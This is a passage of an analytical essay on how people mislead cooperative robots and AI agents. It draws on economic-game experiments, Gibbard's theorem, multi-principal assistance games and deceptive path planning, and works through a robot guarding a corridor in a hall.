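All the differences except the one in the Stag Hunt were statistically significant. People exploited the agent when they could gain by it, and neither distrust nor a wish to beat machines explains the differences. Among second players in the Trust game, 79% had expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% had expected an AI agent to, and they all knew that their partner had cooperated before they chose. In the Stag Hunt, defecting would have put people ahead of a cooperative agent but lowered their own payoff, and they defected hardly more often with agents than with humans.

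Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to make exploitation unmistakable. The first player passes the decision to the second, who can take a safe payoff or pass the decision back and risk getting nothing. Passing it back can't earn the second player more than the safe payoff, so it is an act of kindness. The first player then either splits the reward equally or takes it all. People who took everything from an AI agent reported much less guilt than people who took everything from a human.

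The bystander's calculation in the hall left out guilt. Her lie gained her 3 points and lost her 2, so guilt worth more than 1 point would have kept her honest. If people feel less guilty about fooling a machine, some of those who would be honest with a human guard will lie to the robot. This is a reasonable guess, but still a guess, because the players in these games felt guilty about exploiting someone, not about deceiving them. The second player in the Trust game doesn't have to pretend anything, because the first player has already trusted them with the money.

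A machine's money also belongs to nobody in particular. In follow-up experiments with the Trust and Chicken games, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the agent was earning for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken they cooperated more than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. They didn't test what happens when the agent's loss falls on an identifiable person, as it often does when a robot protects bystanders.

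### Where exploitation weakens

The results don't hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. They had predicted that Japanese participants would exploit AI agents too, though perhaps less than Americans did. Second players in the Trust game cooperated with 66% of humans and 56% of AI agents, a difference that was not statistically significant, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the two rates were almost identical. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The American figures came from the 2021 experiments, so the comparison adds no evidence about whether Americans would still behave the same way.

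Exploitation may also be weaker in groups. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), three people and a computer program played ten rounds of a game with a shared pot. Each player received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally. They told some groups that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. In the final sample of 236 people, this label changed contributions by less than 5 tokens, if it changed them at all.

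Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't reward or punish the program individually. They also couldn't exploit it without hurting people, because each token a player kept cost every other member 0.375 tokens, and two of those three members were human. In the hall, the robot's sacrifice sometimes harms a third party, such as the man waiting at the side door. The bystander might hesitate to lie if they knew he was there, but they may not know.

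People cooperate much more with a machine when they can talk to it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied 234 people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of whom played against a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Without communication, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. They cooperated in 84% when they could chat once before each game, and in 85% when they could chat before every round. With the same opportunities to chat, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with another human.

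The AI in this experiment nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it retaliated when someone defected against it. Each player got 30 points a round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, and a player who defected alone got 37. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average. Against a partner that began by cooperating and then copied her last move, a player could expect 150 points if she always cooperated and 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 if she always defected. If she always defected against a partner that cooperated no matter what, she could expect 185.

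Retaliation alone evidently did not keep people cooperating, since many defected when they couldn't chat. But the results show how much an agent loses by cooperating unconditionally. The robot in the hall is in an even weaker position because it chooses once and cannot respond in a later round.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found a similar weakness in agents that always cooperate. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each time, and exchanged messages before choosing. Some played against other people and others against language-model agents with a selfish, cooperative or fair character. The fair agents gave their own interest slightly more weight than the joint interest. Participants cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with humans, but significantly less with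 the cooperative agents.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. The three kinds of agent differed in other ways too, so this is not a good reason to build agents that break promises, but it does suggest that people respond to whether an agent looks after its own interests. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports a broader reluctance to cooperate with AI. In all five games tested, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. One was a coordination game, so not every unfriendly choice towards a machine is an attempt to profit from it.

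### False promises and false starts

The messages in Wang and colleagues' experiment come closer to deceit. People often agreed to cooperate and then defected, and did so more often with every kind of AI agent than with other humans. Some may have changed their minds after promising, but probably not all of them did. A false promise, like a false goal, misrepresents what a player is going to do.

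It's less clear that the false promises gained anything, because the cooperative agents almost always cooperated anyway. Making a promise also takes no effort, unlike the bystander's detour.

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, by contrast, people kept almost all their promises to cooperate with the AI. The two experiments differed in many respects, but one likely reason for the different results is that Anwar and Georgalos's participants faced the same partner again in the next round. Wang and colleagues' participants moved on to a new partner, as the bystander does once she has left the hall.

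Millard-Ball notes that self-driving cars give pedestrians a reason to behave unpredictably, since stepping into the street may be enough to make a cautious car slow down. The step misleads the car only if the pedestrian then turns back, so that the car has braked for a crossing that never happens. Such a false start is the road equivalent of a false goal. Şahin and colleagues recount an earlier virtual-reality study in which some teenagers noticed that the cars reacted to them and began moving back and forth in the street. They did this for fun rather than to gain an advantage, but they were still using movement to control a machine designed to avoid hurting them.

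A car with Şahin and colleagues' payoffs would be very easy to fool in this way. If q is the probability that a pedestrian will walk out, driving on is worth 1 − 101q to the car and yielding is worth −1, so the car should yield whenever q is above about 2%. If the car initially puts the chance that a person on the pavement will walk out at 1%, it would stop for any movement that is more than twice as likely from someone about to cross as from someone who isn't. A single step east in the hall was stronger evidence than that, at about seven to one.

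A car that cautious would also stop for many people who were only waiting near the kerb, so anyone could hold it up by standing there. If its designers made it less sensitive, it would drive past people who weren't moving but would still brake for those who seemed to be starting to cross. People who wanted to stop it would then have a reason to pretend to start crossing. The less sensitive car would also be slightly more likely to hit someone who really meant to cross.

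## What it costs to misrepresent a goal by acting on it

Making the car less sensitive only changes which movements fool it. When a machine serves several people, a theorem the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 implies that most other rules for turning their behaviour into protection would also give someone a reason to mislead it. But the theorem assumes that people care only about the machine's final decision. Someone who misleads the machine by taking a different route also has to walk the extra distance, and if she minds that enough, she will stay honest.

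### Gibbard's theorem

A rule for turning people's choices into a single outcome is straightforward if each person always has a best choice that does not depend on what the others do. Gibbard proved that if people can have any preferences, such a rule can be straightforward only if one person dictates the outcome or there are just two possible outcomes. The choices can be votes, answers on a form or routes across a hall.

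Suppose three people vote on whether a robot should stand at A, B or C, and a lottery settles any tie. One woman values the places at 5, 4 and 1 points. If the others vote for A and C, she should vote for A. If they vote for B and C, voting for A produces a three-way tie worth 3.3 points to her on average, while voting for B gives her 4 for certain. She therefore needs to know how the others will vote before she can choose her best vote, which may not be for her favourite.

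Gibbard showed in 1978 that even a rule that uses chance can be straightforward only if it is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets one person choose or allows only two outcomes. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is straightforward, because a ballot has no effect unless it is drawn, and then it alone decides the outcome. But with this rule, the robot would ignore two of the three voters every time.

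Kleine Buening and colleagues apply a version of the theorem to AI systems trained on a group's ratings. They show that with *k* raters, any training method that gives nobody a reason to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare. They therefore accept a method that leaves a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each person rates more examples. The method takes the median of the raters' preferences on each feature of the outcome, so someone who is already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating. However, it needs features that can vary independently, and a robot choosing where to stand can't set its effect on the corridor separately from its effect on the side door.

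The hall has one bystander and two places for the robot to stand, so Gibbard's theorem allows a straightforward rule there, and the robot already has one. A gate-goer's best move is to step east whatever anyone else does, but that step is still a lie. The difficulty in the hall is more basic than the one Gibbard identified. Gate-goers and depot-goers both want the corridor open, so if they could announce a destination, they would all announce the depot, and no rule could tell them apart. The step east carries information only because it sets a gate-goer back more than a depot-goer.

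### Computing the best misleading demonstration

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) apply Gibbard's theorem to a robot that watches several people (its principals), infers what each wants, and then acts to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person's route counts as her choice, and the robot's route counts as the outcome. The theorem applies directly if people care only about what the robot does afterwards. Two standard ways around it are to restrict the preferences people may have and to allow payments, but Fickinger and colleagues consider neither realistic for demonstrations.

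One might still hope that the best lie would be too hard to compute. They show that it isn't, at least for one widely used kind of learner. This learner assumes that people plan well but with some noise. It describes each route by adding up its features, such as the number of steps on each type of floor, and it looks for a reward function that would make its own expected totals match the average of the demonstrations. A strategic demonstrator therefore wants that average to equal the totals she would like the robot to have. With *N* people, she aims for

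her target = N × her ideal totals − the sum of everyone else's totals

If no route has exactly those totals, she chooses the one with the smallest squared distance from them, which makes this a least-squares problem.

Suppose two people each demonstrate a ten-step walk over red and blue floor. The first wants the robot to take 4 red steps and 6 blue ones, and the second demonstrates 10 red. If the first person demonstrates her ideal, the average is 7 red and 3 blue. To make the average match her ideal, she would have to demonstrate 2 × (4, 6) − (10, 0), or −2 red and 12 blue, which is impossible. The nearest possible demonstration is 10 blue steps, which brings the average to 5 red and 5 blue, closer to what she wants. If the second person had demonstrated 4 red and 6 blue, the first could have matched her ideal by demonstrating it and would have had no reason to exaggerate.

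On a real map, the program has to find a route with the right totals, using much the same unknowns and constraints as Savas and colleagues' linear program for deceptive routes. Standard software solves such problems quickly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the map. But she needs to know, or guess, the sum of the other demonstrations.

In the gridworld test, the program very quickly found a misleading route, which differed from the one that person would have taken alone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier workshop paper with the same title, describes a test on a grid of five by six cells, with 40 time steps and three features, which the second of two people weighted at 0.9, 1 and 0. The second person did best by being honest when the first cared only about the first feature, but the program found a misleading route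 that did better when the first cared only about the third. A rule is not straightforward when a person's best choice depends on other people in this way. Matching the totals is only a stand-in for the reward the second person would get from the robot, so the earlier paper calls the route an approximate best response.

### When the demonstration itself matters

Demonstrations in real life usually have consequences for the person giving them. Fickinger and colleagues therefore assume that each person maximises

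β × the reward from her own route + the expected reward from the robot's route

Here β is the weight she puts on her own route, and is unrelated to the efficiency setting that goal recognizers use. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn a large enough share of their reward through their own actions. They state that if all rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, every mechanism is straightforward when β is greater than M.

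They give no proof, but the natural argument is short:

1. Call the route that earns her the most her honest route.
2. Since rewards are whole numbers, any worse route earns her at least 1 less, which costs her at least β.
3. The most she can gain by influencing the robot is M, if its route becomes worth M to her instead of 0.
4. If β is greater than M, the worse route therefore loses her more than it can gain, whatever the others do.

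The third step works only if M limits the reward from a whole route, but Fickinger and colleagues define M as the limit on the reward from a single action in a single state. A route of T steps can earn the robot up to T × M, so β must be greater than T × M for the argument to hold. Suppose M is 1, β is 1.5 and routes have two steps. A lie may then lose 1.5 and gain 2, for a net gain of 0.5, even though β is greater than M. For a 40-step route, the bound on β is 40 times the published one. For a single choice, such as a vote, T is 1 and the published bound is right.

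Ties cause another problem. Even a large β only stops her from taking a route that is worse for her, so she can still choose either of two equally good routes, and the better choice may depend on what other people do. The gate-goer has 15 shortest routes. One of them goes straight north and leaves the robot unsure of her goal for four steps, so no value of β would stop her from hiding her goal this way.

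When rewards can be fractions, the published bound becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and the next one down. The bound can be very large if someone barely prefers one thing to another. For a single known bystander, a more useful version divides the most she could gain from the robot by the smallest number of points she could lose by taking a worse route. In the hall, that is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5. She lied because the example implicitly set β to 1. If she had lost 1.6 points per step instead of 1, she would have walked honestly to the gate.

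Even when β is too small to guarantee honesty, it can make lying less common. In the vote over A, B and C, suppose people vote for a place by using it for a while, and this use matters to them as much as the robot's choice. If the others choose B and C, the woman who values the places at 5, 4 and 1 now gets 5 + 3.3 = 8.3 points by choosing A and 4 + 4 = 8 by choosing B, so she is honest. Someone with values of 5, 4.5 and 0.5 would still lie, because choosing B gives them 9 points and choosing A gives them 8.3.

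Fickinger and colleagues worked out how common such people are if each voter divides one unit of value among the three places and every division is equally likely. With β at 0, a third of the possible voters sometimes have a reason to lie. With β at 1, a ninth do. These figures can be checked by hand. Lying pays when

(1 + β) × value of second choice > β × value of first choice + 1/3

and the share of voters who meet this condition is 1 ÷ (3 × (1 + 2β)). At β = 10 it is 1 in 63. It never reaches zero, because some voters are always nearly indifferent between their top two choices. The earlier paper puts the difference between announcing and demonstrating at a ninth of all voters, but it should be two ninths, the difference between a third and a ninth.

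In their gridworld, the strategic demonstrator became honest when β rose above 100, and the two people's total reward increased significantly. This threshold can't be compared with M, because the program balances her reward against a squared distance between feature totals, not against the reward she gets from the robot.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users taught to make racist remarks in less than a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. That seems plausible, since users could have lost their jobs for posting the same remarks there, although some would have had less to lose than others.

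### Making people keep up the act

Even a small loss can deter people from misrepresenting their goals if they incur it often enough. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues study people who take turns controlling a robot. Each person repeatedly pulls one of several levers and receives a reward that only she knows. The robot sees which levers people pull, and at the end it pulls one lever on behalf of everyone.

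Suppose someone's best lever is worth 0.5 to her and her second-best 0.4, so she loses at least 0.1 each time she pulls a lever other than her best. The robot's single pull can't be worth more than 0.5 to her. If she has 50 pulls and lies in more than a tenth of them, she loses more than she could gain. If the robot counts each person's most frequent lever as her vote, she has to lie in at least half of her pulls to change that vote, so with as few as 11 pulls she would lose more by changing it than she could gain. This rule is straightforward in Gibbard's sense, even though it has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes. It escapes Gibbard's theorem because people care about their own pulls as well as the robot's.

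However, honesty doesn't guarantee a good decision. If one person values three levers at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle lever has the highest total value, but neither person will ever pull it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure in which the robot carries out a person's choice only if she has not made it before. Impatient people then go through the levers in order of preference, which reveals their whole ranking. With *m* levers, the ratio of the best possible total to the total the procedure achieves grows no faster than √(m log m).

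A robot that met the same people every day could apply this idea in the hall. It could watch each person cross several times with the corridor blocked, then keep the corridor open for several later crossings if she had stepped east every time. A gate-goer who stepped east to win this protection would lose 2 points on each watched crossing and gain 3 on each protected one. To deter her, the robot would have to watch more than one and a half times as many crossings as it protected, leaving honest depot-goers unprotected on over 60% of their crossings.

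Economists have studied costly misreporting since at least the 1980s. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) cites Deneckere and Severinov's result that asking people for several signals makes many more outcomes achievable, and gets close to the efficient outcome even when misrepresentation costs little.

Araldo and colleagues' regulator takes time to learn, which provides a similar safeguard, though they did not design it as one. The table gives the keen cyclist's total gain and cost, in pounds, from imitating another kind of traveller for 18 trips in their London simulation.

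| How the regulator judges her | Whom she imitates | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts her word at once | Public transport user | 1.47 | 0 |
| Accepts her word at once | Driver | 10.04 | 0 |
| Learns from her choices | Public transport user | 0.36 | 3.34 |
| Learns from her choices | Driver | 0.49 | 3.36 |

Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain on trip *t* is at most R × √((t − 1) × I ÷ 2). R is how much more the largest subsidy is worth to her than the smallest while she keeps up the act. I measures how well a single choice can distinguish the two kinds of traveller. If C is the least that faking can cost her on any trip, lying is certain not to pay as long as

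t < 1 + (2 ÷ I) × (C ÷ R)²

With the London figures, this guarantee lasts for a little over 20 trips. Lying may still lose money after that. Araldo and colleagues calculate that, on average over the long run, the faker is still 13 to 17 pence worse off per trip.

The bound doesn't cover the bystander in the hall, however, because it assumes that a faker picks one profile and sticks to it. Araldo and colleagues justify this assumption by reasoning that people can't carry out very elaborate plans. The bystander's plan is simple, but she stops pretending as soon as the robot commits itself.

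A liar can also benefit from a lie despite bearing all the losses from acting on it. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who give false information to software that acts for them. In one example, two firms each tell a learning program their cost of making one unit of a product, and the programs repeatedly choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and the true cost per unit is 1/2 for both firms.

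| Costs the firms report | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| First reports 3/8, second 1/2 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both report 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own program produce too much, which by itself would hurt the firm. But the rival's program responds by cutting production, and the first firm gains overall. When both firms lie as much as is profitable, both are worse off than if they had been honest. In markets of this type, Kolumbus and Nisan prove that honesty is stable only if at least one firm would produce nothing when both are honest, or if neither has any production costs. They also report that users have a reason to mislead this kind of bidding software in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is always best for people who bid for themselves.

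Someone who sent a delivery robot to the gate could also tell it to head towards the depot first. The robot would still have to take the extra steps, but that would probably burden its owner less than walking them herself.

### How much a detour can prove

For routes, there is a simple relation between how convincing a lie is and how far the liar has to walk. After *k* steps, nobody can be more than *k* steps closer to the depot. If the walker is really going to the gate, her detour so far is *k* minus the progress she has made towards the gate. So

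progress towards the depot − progress towards the gate ≤ extra steps

The simplified recognizer converts the left side into odds. With equal priors and an efficiency setting of 1, a detour of *x* steps can raise the odds of the false goal to at most e^x to one. Two extra steps can raise the posterior to at most 0.88, and four extra steps to at most 0.98. The bystander's single step east reaches the maximum for two extra steps. If a robot requires a posterior of *p* before it protects anyone, a liar has to walk at least ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) extra steps to trigger that protection.

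Misrepresenting a goal adds few steps when the robot has to decide early. Going all the way to the depot and back to the gate would add 12 steps to the gate-goer's trip, far more than the corridor is worth to her. But the robot commits after her third step, when the paths to the two goals have barely separated. Where the paths overlap completely, hiding her goal adds no steps.

The robot could make deception less worthwhile by requiring a posterior of 0.95. A gate-goer would then have to take two of her first three steps east, which would add four steps to her trip and lose her more than the 3 points at stake. But honest depot-goers would have to do the same, and only 3 of their 15 shortest routes do, whereas 12 meet the lower threshold of 0.57.

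Suppose half of the people are going to the depot and half to the gate. The table gives the robot's loss plus the bystander's, averaged per person.

| Posterior the robot requires | Depot-goers choose their steps to suit the rule | Depot-goers pick a shortest route at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.95 | 5.0 | 6.2 |

The stricter rule is better in both columns. But if depot-goers don't know about it, four out of five of them can't get through, and the rule is hardly better than always blocking the corridor, which gives an average loss of 6.5.

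The stricter rule is an example of a general remedy. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers a decision-maker who uses data that people can manipulate, such as a bank using credit scores. It proves that the decision-maker should commit to responding less strongly than the data seem to justify. In the paper's illustration, the bank would give the data a weight of 1 if nobody manipulated them, and would settle at 0.7 if it kept adjusting to people's behaviour. The best weight is lower still, perhaps 0.6, even though the more honest data the bank then receives would justify 0.75. The bank has to keep to the lower weight because people would manipulate the data more if it raised the weight. The robot would have a similar reason to relax the stricter rule whenever somebody reached 0.88. With no gate-goers pretending, that person would almost certainly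 need the corridor, but the robot would still have to block it.

Frankel and Kartik also explain when a costly signal works perfectly. Those who deserve more have to find the signal cheaper, as depot-goers do when they step east. The signal becomes unreliable when people also differ in how easily they can fake it. An extra step might cost an ordinary walker 1 point, someone with time to kill a quarter of a point and someone on crutches 3 points:

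| Gate-goer | Cost of two extra steps | Cost of four extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker | 2 | 4 |
| Person with time to kill | 0.5 | 1 |
| Person on crutches | 6 | 12 |

The open corridor is worth 3 points to each person. Under the lower threshold, everyone except the person on crutches misrepresents their goal. Under the higher threshold, the person in no hurry still does, and the robot can't make this any harder because nobody can reach a posterior above 0.98 in three steps.

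Honest people also differ in how clearly their routes reveal their goals. A blind man going to the depot might follow a tactile strip that runs up the middle of the hall and then turns east along the north wall. His route is as short as any other, but after three steps the robot's posterior that he is going to the depot is only 0.50, so it blocks the corridor under either rule. The robot would therefore block a man who needs the corridor, while keeping it open for a gate-goer who has time to spare and hardly needs it.

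Higher stakes make this worse. Frankel and Kartik (*Muddled Information*, 2019) find that as people gain more from taking an action, the action reveals more about how easily they can fake it and less about what they would have done naturally. If an open corridor were worth 10 points to every gate-goer, ordinary walkers would take the four extra steps as well. Only the gate-goers who find walking hardest would still walk honestly under the stricter rule.

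## Observers that expect to be deceived

Some people mind walking a few extra steps so little that nothing deters them from taking a misleading route. A robot that infers goals from routes has to allow for this deception. It can trust a person less when her route makes no sense, learn from how earlier encounters ended, or change when and where people have to reveal their goals.

### Doubting people who waste steps

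Ramírez and Geffner's formula can assign a higher probability to the leading goal as a walker's behaviour becomes stranger, as it did after the bystander's detour through the gate. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina prove that this probability always rises when the wasted steps add the same amount to the path cost to every goal.

They correct this with a rationality measure. For each goal, the recognizer divides the cost of the best route from the start by the cost of the best route that includes the steps the walker has already taken. The measure is the highest of these ratios. It equals 1 as long as she is on a best route to at least one goal, and it falls once she has taken steps that are wasted for every goal. The recognizer raises the measure to a power γ and uses the result as its efficiency setting β, so the goal probabilities become more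 even as she wastes more steps.

Masters and Sardina tested this on a walker who set out for one of three goals and then kept looping back to the same cell. With γ = 2, the leading goal had a probability of 0.98 when she first reached the cell, 0.58 on her second visit and 0.34 on her tenth. The ranking never changes, so a false goal that is ahead stays ahead, but by a smaller margin.

After that detour, the bystander has taken 11 steps and has 7 left to the depot, so the measure is 10 ÷ 18, or 0.56. With γ at 2, the depot's posterior falls from 0.88 to 0.65. A robot that required 0.8 to leave the corridor open would now block it, but with the payoffs used so far, the robot requires only 0.57 and would still leave it open.

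If she goes north, north, east instead, she is on a shortest route to the depot, so the measure stays at 1 and the posterior at 0.88. The correction therefore affects only liars who take inefficient routes. An observer using it also can't distinguish such a liar from a visitor who mistook the gate for the depot and turned back.

A detour is a poor sign of deceit, because the person taking it may be making their destination obvious. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments in which people often recognised the goal of a very inefficient movement quickly and correctly, and took longer to recognise the goals of efficient ones.

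Le, Singh and Miller (2021), in *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents through Planning and Gaze*, infer a person's goal from her movements and from where she looks and for how long. Their recognizer relies less on her gaze when the gaze itself seems deceptive. They tested it on 30 people who had to drive a VIP to a destination in a simple game, and on 40 people playing the board game Ticket to Ride. It predicted deceptive players' goals significantly better than an earlier recognizer that treated all gaze as honest, and it still worked on honest players.

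Players in an earlier study gave away their intentions through their gaze even when they knew their opponents could see it. A robot with a good camera might therefore catch the bystander glancing at the gate. But Le and colleagues note that people also avert their eyes because they lack confidence or because it is customary in their culture. The robot also could not use gaze to learn anything about the blind man who follows the tactile strip.

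### Observers who keep their first impression

In *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) drop a different assumption, that the observer reasons perfectly. They want to predict what a fallible person will believe, so that a planner can deceive them more effectively. In their model, the observer's conclusion after each step becomes the prior for the next. The observer is most confident when the latest step fits what she already believed. She also takes in only one thing at a time, favours whatever fits her expectations, and gradually forgets what she saw.

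In one of their examples, a walker zigzags between two goals and then stops at a third. The observer still gives one of the first two a probability of 0.96.

Even without the lapses of attention and memory, such an observer would be easy to fool in the hall. Suppose she assigns the depot a probability of 0.88 after the bystander moves north, north, east. If the bystander then walks three cells west, to within two steps of the gate, her probability for the depot is still 0.77, while the simplified recognizer's is 0.02. A robot designed to reason like a human guard could be easier to deceive than a naive one, because the bystander could turn back sooner.

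### Learning from earlier encounters

An observer that keeps meeting the same deceiver can learn its habits. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, by Cao, Xu and colleagues, tests this over 400 consecutive encounters. In each one, an agent walks to its goal on a grid with large obstacles and five possible goals. The observer sees the first 40% to 60% of the route and gives each goal a probability. It then receives the whole route and the true goal, and updates its neural network once. The agent finds out what the observer predicted, so it can adapt too.

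At the start, the observer had been trained only on shortest paths. Cao and colleagues used grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 cells and repeated each experiment 100 times with different random seeds. They compared five agents, including an honest one and two that used fixed methods of deception from earlier research. One of these methods was Liu and colleagues' ambiguity model. It did fairly well at first because the observer had never seen a deceptive route, but its routes changed little and the observer learned where they led. By the last encounter, the observer recognised the agent's goal early in the route.

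A fourth agent adjusted its behaviour after every encounter to lower the probability that the observer had just assigned to its true goal. It also became less deceptive over time, because each adjustment was suited to the observer as it had been in the last encounter, and the observer had learned more by the next one.

The fifth agent, Deceptive Meta Planning, makes the same kind of adjustment but also plans for the observer's learning. After every two encounters, it changes the starting point for its adjustments, looking for one that will keep them effective as the observer learns more. Throughout the 400 encounters, observers gave its true goal a lower probability than any other agent's. Its routes were slightly longer than the others' and much more varied. When it reset its starting point after every encounter instead, it did about as badly as the fourth agent.

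In a separate test, pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but they caught the anticipating planner least often, and its capture rate rose most slowly.

These results are good evidence that a fixed deceptive strategy becomes less effective over repeated encounters, but weaker evidence for why the anticipating planner stayed effective for longer. The mathematical argument for anticipation depends on second-order terms, which describe how the current route will change what the observer learns from it. To save computation, the program used an approximation that ignores these terms, so the variety of its routes may explain much of its success. It is also unclear whether the true goal changed between encounters. If it stayed the same for all 400, the observer could have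 improved just by remembering it.

### Changing when and where people reveal their goals

An observer that can act on its beliefs is not necessarily safer from deception. In Suttle and colleagues' simulations, the observer could put an obstacle at one of several points on the map. On one map, their planner feinted to the right to draw the obstacle there, which left the shortest path to the real goal open. The planner could gain from deceiving the observer only because the observer could intervene.

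Their planner did best in the critical deception window, the period when a small change in the walker's position greatly changes the observer's beliefs and an obstacle greatly lengthens the walker's trip. The window ran from steps 1 to 5 on one map and from steps 19 to 30 on the other.

The robot in the hall could do better by keeping the corridor clear until her sixth step and deciding then, instead of after her third. Every shortest route to the depot reaches the northeast corner on the sixth step, so the robot could leave the corridor open only for people who are there at that point. A gate-goer would have to add four steps to her trip to be there, and the open corridor is worth only 3 points to her. Honest depot-goers could take any shortest route, so the robot would no longer block the blind man, who also reaches the corner after six steps. However, the robot would have to delay its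 own job by three steps, and a gate-goer with time to spare would still make the detour.

Observers who control the floor plan can also change it so that people's goals become clear sooner. In *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (2015), Keren, Gal and Karpas analyse settings by the maximum number of steps someone can take before her goal becomes clear. They include people who take inefficient routes, whether on purpose or by mistake.

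Dey, Ruggerio and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing a Model-Agnostic Measure of Graph Counterdeceptiveness via Reattachment*, design road networks to expose a traveller's destination early. For each destination, they find the last point on a route there from which she could still reach a different destination, and measure the remaining distance. If several routes lead to a destination, they use the one that gives the observer the least warning. The network's score is the shortest of these distances.

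They prove that, for any construction budget that can connect all the destinations, at least one of the best networks is a tree, with a single route to each destination. This is because if two routes lead to the same place, the designer can remove one without lowering the score. Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known method solves large cases quickly. Their program instead starts with a workable tree, then repeatedly detaches a destination that gives little warning and reconnects it somewhere better. On ten tiny grids where they could check every possible tree, the program reached 63% of the best score on average. On larger maps, it increased the warning distance by up to 40 times over the best tree it started from.

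For a considerate agent, this remedy partly defeats the purpose. Someone heading to the depot has 15 shortest routes across the open floor, but a tree would leave her only one, and a robot or a fallen box on that route would cut her off. Klassen and colleagues' oily truck could spare the raccoon only because the animal had another way to reach the fountain.

### The corridor with a wary robot

Suppose the robot can't wait and nobody can rebuild the hall. Rows of chairs keep everyone on the middle column for the first two steps, so the third step is the only clue to where someone is going. Half of the bystanders need the depot, and they all step east. As before, the robot loses 7 points if it leaves the corridor open, while a depot-goer gains 10 and a gate-goer gains 3. A gate-goer who steps east to mislead the robot loses 2 points. The robot now knows all this and expects some people to lie.

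If the robot believed everyone who stepped east, every gate-goer would step east. Only half of the people stepping east would then need the depot, which is less than the 4/7 needed to make an open corridor worthwhile, so the robot would do better to block it. But if the robot always blocked the corridor, no gate-goer would lie. Everyone who stepped east would then need the depot, and the robot would do better to open it. The only stable outcome is for some gate-goers to lie and for the robot to open the corridor for some of the people who step east, in proportions at which neither side would gain by changing.

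Let q be the share of gate-goers who lie. The probability that someone who steps east needs the depot is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5q), which simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + q). The robot is indifferent between opening and blocking when

(10 + 3q) ÷ (1 + q) = 7

so q is 3/4. A step east now raises the depot's posterior only from 0.50 to 0.57, not to 0.88.

Let r be the share of claims that the robot honours. A gate-goer is indifferent between lying and honesty when her expected gain equals the cost of her detour:

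3r = 2

so r is 2/3. Honest depot-goers therefore find the corridor blocked a third of the time, and lose 3.33 points on average.

The table compares this outcome with other rules. The last column shows the robot's loss plus the bystander's, including any extra steps, averaged over everyone who enters.

| Robot's rule | Depot-goer's loss | Gate-goer's loss | Robot's loss | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
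| Believes every step east | 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Expects lies and honours 2/3 of claims | 3.33 | 3 | 4.08 | 7.25 |
| Always blocks | 10 | 3 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Commits to honouring just under 2/3 | 3.33 | 3 | 2.33 | 5.5 |
| Waits until the sixth step | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | 5, plus the cost of waiting |

The wary robot gains nothing from watching people. Whenever someone steps east, opening and blocking score equally under its formula, so it does no better than if it always blocked the corridor. Excluding the liars' detours, the average total loss is 6.5 points under both rules. The detours add 0.75, so people would be better off overall if the robot always blocked, although depot-goers would lose 10 points instead of 3.33.

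The robot can do better if it can commit to a policy in advance. If it accepts slightly fewer than two thirds of claims, regardless of what it believes at the time, claimants no longer gain by lying, and every claim is true. It must then keep rejecting just over a third of claims even though it knows they are honest. Frankel and Kartik's bank faced the same temptation to abandon its policy after committing to put a low weight on credit scores.

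An honest person's loss depends on how many points a liar gives up by lying, not on how many people lie. If only one person in ten needed the depot, one gate-goer in 12 would lie, but the robot would still honour only two thirds of claims. If a liar gave up 1 point for the false step instead of 2, the robot would honour only a third of claims, and honest depot-goers would lose 6.67 points on average.

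Real people are unlikely to settle on exactly these proportions. If too many lied, a learning robot would become stricter. That would discourage lying, and the robot would then become more trusting again. This cycle could repeat for a long time.

### When nobody tells the robot the truth

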